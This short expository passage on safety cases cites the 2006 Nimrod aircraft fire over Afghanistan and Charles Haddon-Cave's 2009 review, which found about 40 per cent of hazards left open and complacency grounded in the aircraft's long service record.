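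People may also fail to act on the gaps that a safety case records. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.
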